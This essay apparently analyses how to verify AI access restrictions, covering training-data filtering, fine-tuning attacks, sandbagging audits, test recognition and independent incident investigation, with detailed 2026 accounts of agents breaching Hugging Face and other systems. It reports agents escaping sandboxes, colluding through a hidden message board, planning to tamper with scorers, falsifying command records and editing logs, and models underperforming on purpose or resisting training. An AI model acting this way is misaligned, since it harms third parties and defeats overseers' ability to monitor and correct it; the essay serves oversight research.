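A model that was never trained on texts about a subject should have less knowledge of it to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. One design removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. Another used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

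Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a version of the test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored about as well as random guessing.

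The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by later training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the later training but had no effect on the filtered models.

This is strong evidence that filtering removes more than unlearning does. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars to rent. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The filtered models were also small by 2026 standards, and the test measured background knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

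When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could still use it. A search tool could supply such passages, although a person with the same tool could also read them directly. One kind of later training stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could make use of this weakness by leaving dual-use knowledge out of a hosted model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. This would make an auditor's job much simpler, because the database log would show who received the knowledge. The developer would still have to stop other users from finding the same texts elsewhere and pasting them into their prompts.

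Partial filtering of training data may remove very little capability. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology data in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. A developer that says it filtered its data should therefore report how much remained and show the model's results beside those of a comparable unfiltered model.

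Research from 2026 has concentrated on how finely to filter data and how to measure durability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful texts. *DETER* (2026) notes that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. It therefore adjusts its attack to be as effective as possible and measures how much fine-tuning the protected model needs to match an unfiltered one.

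That unfiltered comparison is often missing. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on viral genomes and improved some dual-use abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the lost ability came back. To avoid this problem, the study trains protein models of several sizes with different levels of filtering and measures how much computing it takes to recover what each one lost.

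### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer sells a cyber model in two versions, one public and one with safeguards off. It has also trained a second model without texts on exploit development, and says this filtered model can't write exploits. An evaluator turns off the filtered model's refusals and gives all three the same 100 exploit tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. All figures are invented.

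| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Public version | 5% |
| Safeguards-off version of the same model | 80% |
| Filtered model | 10% |
| Filtered model after brief fine-tuning | 25% |

The public version solved 5% of the tasks and the version with safeguards off solved 80%, so the underlying model has the ability. The safeguards block access to most of it for users who ask directly. The evaluator can't tell from these two figures how much of it a skilled jailbreaker would get access to.

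The public version scored lower than the filtered model, but it would be more dangerous if its weights were stolen. A thief could remove the safeguards and have a model that solves 80% of the tasks, whereas a thief who took the filtered model would start with one that solves 10%.

The difference between 80% and 10% suggests that filtering removed much of the capability. To attribute the whole difference to filtering, the evaluator needs to know that the two models are otherwise alike. If the filtered model is also half the size of the other, its size may explain part of the difference.

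The filtered model solved ten tasks before any fine-tuning, so the developer's claim is already false. The developer could accurately have said that the model "writes far fewer exploits than our main model."

Fine-tuning then raised the score by 15 points, about a fifth of the 70-point gap. With 100 tasks per run, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 5 to 25 points, if the runs are treated as independent. With only 20 tasks, the same scores would have meant two tasks solved before fine-tuning and five after, a difference that could easily be chance.

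The evaluator also has to work out whether the fine-tuning uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. If the model improved only on techniques that appeared in the training examples, the fine-tuning probably taught them. If it also improved on very different techniques, some of the ability was probably there already, perhaps because the filter missed some texts. The evaluator needs to know this to judge the filter, but a thief would benefit from the extra 15 points either way.

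Finally, 25% is a lower bound. If the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped, a longer run would probably have raised it further. The evaluator could write, "Fine-tuning on 200 examples for ten chip-hours raised the score to 25%, where it levelled off." A reader could then compare that effort with the effort a real attacker might make.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may score below its ability on a test even when no safeguard intervenes, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen rigging its cars to hide their high emissions. Careless training could also cause sandbagging, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform as part of a strategy.

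*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. One of these imitated a much smaller model on many tasks, and the other underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools. The remaining three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to mislead the investigators.

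A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to find the underperformers. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three honest models, and the only model they recommended deploying was one of the two underperformers.

In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on one correct demonstration exposed the model that underperformed broadly, and the team finished with two correct answers out of five. They ran out of time before trying this training on the hacking exercises. When the researchers later did so, the other underperformer's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from its hidden trigger. Some honest models also improved, one by ten points on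 difficult science questions.

Fine-tuning was therefore much better at bringing out full performance than at showing who had been hiding it. A monitoring body may need only to measure full performance. It can use the score after fine-tuning to decide how strictly a developer should limit access, whatever caused the earlier low score. It needs to establish the cause only if it wants to accuse the developer of cheating.

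Training the underperforming models to stop refusing did not improve their performance at all. A developer could in good faith remove every refusal from a safeguards-off version and still hand over a model that underperforms. The evaluator should therefore fine-tune even a safeguards-off version on the kind of task it wants to measure.

The exercise can't give a reliable detection rate because it included only ten models across a practice game and the final game. The red team also trained underperformance into models directly, as a dishonest developer might, but the result may not closely resemble underperformance that arises without deliberate training.

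In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by changing the models' internal activity. A setting for this method derived from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the right setting depended on how the researchers had induced the underperformance, which an outside evaluator wouldn't know.

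Other results show where training can fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that training would have rewarded, including on biosecurity tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) reports that demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning reliably restored performance, even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. Neither step was reliable alone, and the combination worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from real use. Otherwise it could perform well in training and underperform afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas a long hacking project would give a model many more chances to fail unnoticed.

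### Models that recognise a test

Many current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. The weakest scored 76%, and guessing would give 50%. Among each closed developer's models, the newest did best.

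The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives some evidence on both. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. When researchers deleted the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Those actions concern honesty, not skill, so the result doesn't show that o3 would hide an ability to write exploits. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have fine-tuning access and versions with reduced safeguards, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

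Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research test it was taking and got around the measurement. The paper proposes an audit that reports a restricted claim instead of a score alone. For an exploit test, the audit could report that the model failed on tasks it could probably identify as exercises, and that nobody had tested it on realistic ones.

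Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building tasks from real work, such as old projects that approved customers have agreed to share. They can also run the same task in an obvious test setting and a realistic one. If the scores differ and the evaluator has ruled out cheating, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

### What people can already get elsewhere

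Even an accurate score doesn't measure how much a restriction protects people, because attackers may already have a model that is just as good. In the invented example, the fine-tuned filtered model solved 25% of the tasks. Restricting it achieves almost nothing if a model that anyone can download for free solves 30%, but may help a great deal if the best free model solves only 3%.

OpenAI used this comparison before it released gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to OpenAI's "High" level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

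Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous biology but didn't do the same to the competing open models. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. A developer that put more effort into eliciting its competitors' abilities than its own model's would make its own model look safer by comparison than it was. An evaluator should give every model in the comparison the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and measurements that would make this easier.

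The comparison also has to be recent. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that justifies strict access rules in January may be freely available by the end of the year. A monitoring body could repeat the baseline test every few months and stop auditing restrictions on abilities that are already freely available. It should also keep the older baselines, because if each developer releases a model slightly stronger than the last free one, every release will look harmless by comparison, even though together they may make a dangerous ability available to everyone.

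## Who should lead an investigation

A jailbreak report, an odd login or a call from a victim may suggest that an access restriction has failed. Somebody then has to find out who got in, what they obtained and whether others did the same. The developer has the records and the engineers, so it usually investigates first. The argument for giving the lead to an independent evaluator has five premises:

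1. The developer gains if the investigation finds no breach.
2. This interest affects what its staff look for and what they report.
3. An independent evaluator doesn't share the interest.
4. The evaluator can get the evidence and has the skill to read it.
5. The benefit of independence outweighs the delay and the risk of leaks.

### What the developer gains

A confirmed breach can drive away a developer's customers, and it may lead a government to restrict the model, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The developer often decides whether to tell anyone about the breach. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam complains that reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

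But a developer also has good reasons to find a breach. An intruder with one login may be looking for another, and a victim may go public before the developer does. So the developer usually wants to know about a breach but would prefer that nobody else did. The first premise therefore applies much more strongly to publishing results than to stopping an attack. Still, the developer saves money by not looking very hard, and can then truthfully say it has found nothing.

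### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The best evidence that conflicts of interest change what investigators report comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors worked for separate firms, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. A randomly chosen group kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

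- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor couldn't win the job by promising a good result.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technical staff went back and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants in that group also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the researchers had changed only the audits, and a plant has more reason to meet the limit when it can't get a false clean report.

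Who pays an investigator matters as much as who employs them. The usual auditors were already outsiders, but an auditor who reported a violation risked losing next year's contract to a more accommodating firm. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator creates the same risk, even if the evaluator has its own office and a strict code of ethics. A monitoring body could instead collect fees from all developers, pay evaluators from the pool and choose which one investigates each incident.

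The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment would also help less with AI, because perhaps only a handful of organisations can investigate a large developer. If there are three, each will expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. An AI investigation is also harder to check than a chimney measurement, which a second engineer can repeat, because the investigator often has to judge what an ambiguous record means.

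Repeat checks would transfer more easily. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 accounts and wrongly clears 20 of them. If a second evaluator rereads 30 accounts chosen at random, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 20. An evaluator who knows this has good reason to read carefully the first time.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both investigated AI models that had got out of cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents don't show whether either company's vetting of users works, because they concern what the models did rather than who used them. But like access auditors, the investigators had to find a few bad sessions in an enormous set of records and decide what had happened in them.

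OpenAI was running agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the test. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some gained it and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

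OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal software server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
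- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI had an interest in keeping its tests running, but staff could have made the same decisions simply because they were busy and treated each alert as a separate technical fault. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the message board. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone hid a finding, although OpenAI wrote it. If overload was the cause, more staff might have helped as much as an outside investigator.

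OpenAI's report also counts somewhat against the second premise, because a company that only wanted to protect itself could have left the warnings out. Axios put them in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But when OpenAI published its report, Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach and outside investigators were about to publish their own report, so we can't tell how much OpenAI would have disclosed about a breach that no one else had noticed.

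### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the day the review began. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations.

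The earliest breaches dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The transcripts were their only warning, and nobody had read them closely enough.

Reading a random sample of runs would probably not have helped. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so a sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. Anthropic needed a targeted search for signs of internet access, which software could have done in April.

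Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. According to its alignment assessment of September 2026, the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set containing a fourth breach, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

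Anthropic found the fourth breach itself, but it might not have done so if it hadn't had to prepare records for METR. An outside review can therefore improve an investigation even before the reviewers see any records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, and Claude appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

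The July explanation was more favorable to Anthropic's product. This is consistent with the second premise, but also with Anthropic's account that it wanted to disclose quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis. The company corrected itself before METR had finished, which is evidence that insiders can revise a convenient conclusion. A monitoring body could reduce the problem by asking for the facts within days and the explanation later.

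### What outside evaluators depend on

An outside evaluator doesn't lose sales when it finds a breach, but it may depend on the developer in other ways.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to their models. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI before the model's release. If a developer can do this to a government institute, a small nonprofit has reason to worry that it will lose access after a harsh report.

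Developers may also control what evaluators publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". A developer may have good security reasons for redacting findings, but readers can't check the reasons or the findings.

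Evaluators also have an interest in dramatic findings, which bring attention and perhaps donations. METR, which would presumably get some of the work, has called for more independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These interests are a reason to have a second evaluator recheck a sample, but only a weak reason to doubt any particular result.

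Governments aren't neutral either. CAISI, for example, is part of the department that suspended Fable 5. A government might prefer that an investigation find few problems if it uses the restricted model for its own security work, or serious ones if it wants new powers over developers.

An outside firm can be part of the incident. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic says that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It then carried out its July review with Irregular. This was practical because Irregular knew how the tests worked, but it meant that both companies were investigating themselves and could be harmed by what they found.

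Irregular was supplying tests, so its mistake is weak evidence of how well outsiders investigate, though it does show that involving another company adds a place where controls can fail. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that AISI reported in its own testing of Mythos 5. A monitoring body should therefore ask how each evaluator is connected to the incident. METR, for example, would be a poor choice to lead an investigation of a breach that began on METR's computers.

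### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. This is the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can get the evidence and understand it.

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's opening statement, which the site beSpacific reprinted in August 2026. They didn't take payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they found the data incomplete. METR (2026) said the broader data from the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, greatly strengthened the report.

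*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research counted over 70,000 messages and files on the board.

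The agents had found a way to produce the answers to their test within hours. They then worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to their tasks, although it also describes attempts to deceive the scorer. The outsiders added an explanation as well as detail, and the difference matters for prevention. A developer that thinks its agents were looking for answers might hide the answers better, but that wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers from concealing how they got them.

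| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | May to July, including the response |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation | The break-in, earlier warnings, OpenAI's response and planned fixes |
| Evidence | Transcripts and message-board records supplied by OpenAI | OpenAI's own systems, with help from security firms and Hugging Face |
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
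| Left out | Safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation | Much of the detail on how agents cooperated |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the page counts and notes that METR and Redwood covered a narrower period. OpenAI defined that period, so the independent investigation excluded the earlier warnings and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the parts that reflect worst on its management. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it.

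So OpenAI arranged an independent report on what its agents did, but nobody independent examined the actions of its staff. An investigation of an access restriction would have the same gap if the evaluator could study an intruder's requests but not the decision to approve the intruder's account.

### What the investigators couldn't check

METR and Redwood had limited means of checking their evidence. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the message-board activity. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no signs of redaction, but METR had no independent copy to compare them with.

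The agents had also interfered with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. Greenblatt says the cases the investigators saw were obvious tests of the trick. Agents changed some other activity logs, but the investigators didn't see them successfully edit the original source of the transcripts. An auditor of access logs usually worries that the developer or a user will change a record. These cases show that the model might too, so the logging software has to be somewhere the model can't reach.

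The investigators also lacked time to read everything. Three people had at most 18 working days between them at OpenAI, so each would have had to read about 70 long transcripts a day. They relied on AI models for much of the reading. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader cites METR's estimate that the AI reading used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for.

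METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the AI analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitoring software on its own incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems weren't real. An investigator should therefore have AI readers judge what a model or user did before showing them the stated reasons. Using a model from a different developer would also help, though the developer under investigation would have to let its records go to that company or run the other model on its own premises.

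The investigators couldn't query the main model behind the attack either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from research. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning it with small changes to find out what caused its behaviour, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

Despite these limits, the investigation supports the fourth premise fairly well. Three outsiders learned a complicated system quickly enough to notice that their data were incomplete, get more, and publish findings that surprised at least one of them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator recalls assuming that press reports about agents leaving "notes" were garbled. The main obstacles were OpenAI's terms and too little time, and a better agreement could fix both.

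### Delay and leaks

The developers contained these incidents faster than any outsider could have, because an outside evaluator would have spent hours learning how the systems were laid out. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Outside investigations have started slowly. METR and Redwood published their report 37 days after OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face. Anthropic announced a signed agreement with METR on 9 September, nearly six weeks after it disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's agreement is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, lets employees share confidential information with METR, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

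An access investigation could lose its evidence within six weeks. Under Anthropic's default 30-day retention, an evaluator who arrived on day 41 would find little more than billing records and flagged text unless somebody had stopped the deletion. The developer therefore has to preserve the records on the first day, before anyone has agreed who will read them.

The risk of leaks is a more serious objection to using outside evaluators in some cases than in others. Evaluators may see unreleased models, customers' private work and methods for getting past safeguards. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In that review of the monitoring system, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left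 the building. These precautions make copying harder at fairly low cost.

Secrecy about the results does more harm. In the pilot review, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could at least state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assurance makes a report much more useful to readers.

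The fifth premise therefore does not hold during the first hours of an incident or for minor incidents. A developer with hundreds of approved firms may have a suspicious login every day, and six weeks of outside work on each would be excessive. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. An evaluator could then recheck a random sample of the minor cases, including some that the developer closed as false alarms.

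### Internal audit

A developer can also make some of its own staff less dependent on the people they check by setting up an internal audit department, which examines the company's controls and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers who run those controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that such departments are standard in banks and listed companies.

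Internal auditors could check access controls, logging and incident response throughout the year. They already work under the company's security rules, so sensitive records don't have to leave the company. They are also there every week, so an internal auditor reviewing closed alerts at OpenAI in early July might have asked why a run that used a server as a "network pivot" had been allowed to continue.

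Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and can give them different levels of access depending on the task. This is more flexible than a wholly outside audit, but the company still chooses and pays the specialists, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Reporting to the board protects auditors from the manager whose decision they criticise, but not from an interest that the whole company shares. Directors may also want to avoid a scandal before a share sale. OpenAI (2026) says that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review of the Hugging Face incident and that outside security advisers helped. This may well have improved the review, but outsiders can't see which questions the committee asked. Internal auditors are probably best at finding problems early and keeping the records in order, so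 that an outside investigation can start quickly.

### Dividing the work

A workable arrangement would have the developer lead at the start of an investigation, when its speed matters most. The evaluator would take over once people have to decide what to examine and what to publish, because independence is most important for those decisions.

| Task | Who leads | Main protection against mistakes or bias |
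|---|---|---|
| Containment | Developer | Records each emergency change and informs the monitoring body the same day |
| Preserving evidence | Developer | Stops automatic deletion and sends hashes of the copied records to the monitoring body |
| Scope | Monitoring body, advised by the evaluator | The evaluator can extend the dates and systems covered if the evidence leads there |
| Analysis | Independent evaluator | The developer's engineers explain the systems; a second evaluator rechecks a sample |
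| Publication | Independent evaluator | The developer can correct facts and request redactions; the monitoring body settles disputes |

Suppose a developer notices that an approved security firm's login is being used in two countries at once to request exploits. The developer's staff suspend the login within the hour. Before changing anything else, they copy the firm's requests, its login records and the approval file, and stop the 30-day deletion for every account that made similar requests. If they have to shut down a server to contain the incident, they copy its contents first where they safely can.

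The monitoring body shouldn't limit the investigation to the developer's description of the case, which may be one stolen password and one week. It could start with the whole period since the firm's approval, and include the developer's reasons for closing earlier alerts. The evaluator might then find that the same person had used three other firms' logins, or that a reviewer had noticed the problem in the first month. The evaluator would have no right to look for either if the scope were one login and one week.

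The developer's engineers should answer the evaluator's questions during the analysis, because an outsider may mistake a routine test for an attack. The evaluator should record their answers and check important explanations against the logs. An engineer who approved the account under investigation can explain that decision but shouldn't choose which records the evaluator sees.

The evaluator then writes the report and gives the developer a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and ask for redactions. Customers' names and working exploits can reasonably be removed, but a missed warning should stay in, even if it is embarrassing. In the published version, the evaluator should mark each redaction, give the reason for it, and state whether the missing text affects the conclusions. If the developer still disagrees with a finding, it can publish its reply alongside the report.

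## The access and legal powers evaluators need

An evaluator can lead an investigation only if it has access to the evidence. It needs records of approvals and logins, the text of requests and sometimes a customer's own files to check who used a restricted capability and for what (claims 1 and 2). Checking that nobody else can obtain the capability (claim 3) requires permission to attack the public version and, preferably, access to a version without safeguards for comparison. Checking that the records are complete and true (claim 4) requires evidence that the developer couldn't have edited. In late 2026, evaluators in the United States got most of this access only when a developer agreed to it.

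### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what evaluators can do with a model, what they know about it, and how much time they have.

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it.

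An evaluator needs only black-box access to test a version with its safeguards off, because the test consists of sending requests. But brief fine-tuning, which was the best way to bring out hidden abilities in the sandbagging tests, requires white-box access. The developer can let the evaluator fine-tune the model through an interface on the developer's servers, without handing over the weights.

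Useful information about the model includes its training data, its deployment settings, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. For example, an evaluator that knows which requests a classifier was trained to catch can concentrate on those the classifier might miss.

Evaluators' time with a model has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators who must wait for the public version also face limits on how many requests they can send. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attack works at most 0.1% of the time. With a limit of 100 requests a day, this takes a month.

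Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels and match each level to a term in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
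| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The match with the code is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Since the code accepts any of the three terms as appropriate, a developer could presumably argue that AL1 is enough even for a very capable model.

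The levels are designed for testing what a model can do, so they cover information about the model, not its users. An evaluator with AL3 access could fine-tune the developer's strongest model without ever seeing an access log. AL3 is therefore excellent for verifying claim 3 but almost useless for claims 1 and 2.

### How much deception an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit of a company provides. AAL-1 is a fairly short audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company.

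At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less on trust. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Applied to an access restriction, these descriptions suggest roughly the following requirements.

| Claim | What the evaluator must see or do | Level probably needed |
|---|---|---|
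| 1. Only approved people reached the capability | Read approvals, logins and request records, including those of staff and contractors | AAL-2 |
| 2. They used it for approved purposes | Read requests and applications; ask customers for contracts | AAL-2, plus customers' cooperation |
| 3. Everyone else cannot obtain it | Attack the public version and each lower tier; compare them with a safeguards-off version | AAL-1 |
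| 4. The records are complete and true | Compare the records with evidence outside the developer's control | AAL-2 to find mistakes, AAL-4 to rule out deliberate deception |

An AAL-2 audit supports claims 1 and 2 only if the developer isn't hiding records. This is a serious limitation, but many failures don't involve a dishonest developer. In the Mythos Preview case, access reportedly came through a contractor's environment. An AAL-1 audit of the model could easily have missed this, while an AAL-2 auditor should have asked which suppliers could reach the model.

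### What METR asked for

METR set out the access it wants in October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it to produce evidence on three subjects:

- Alignment, which includes analysing internal incidents and whether training might hide signs of worse behaviour.
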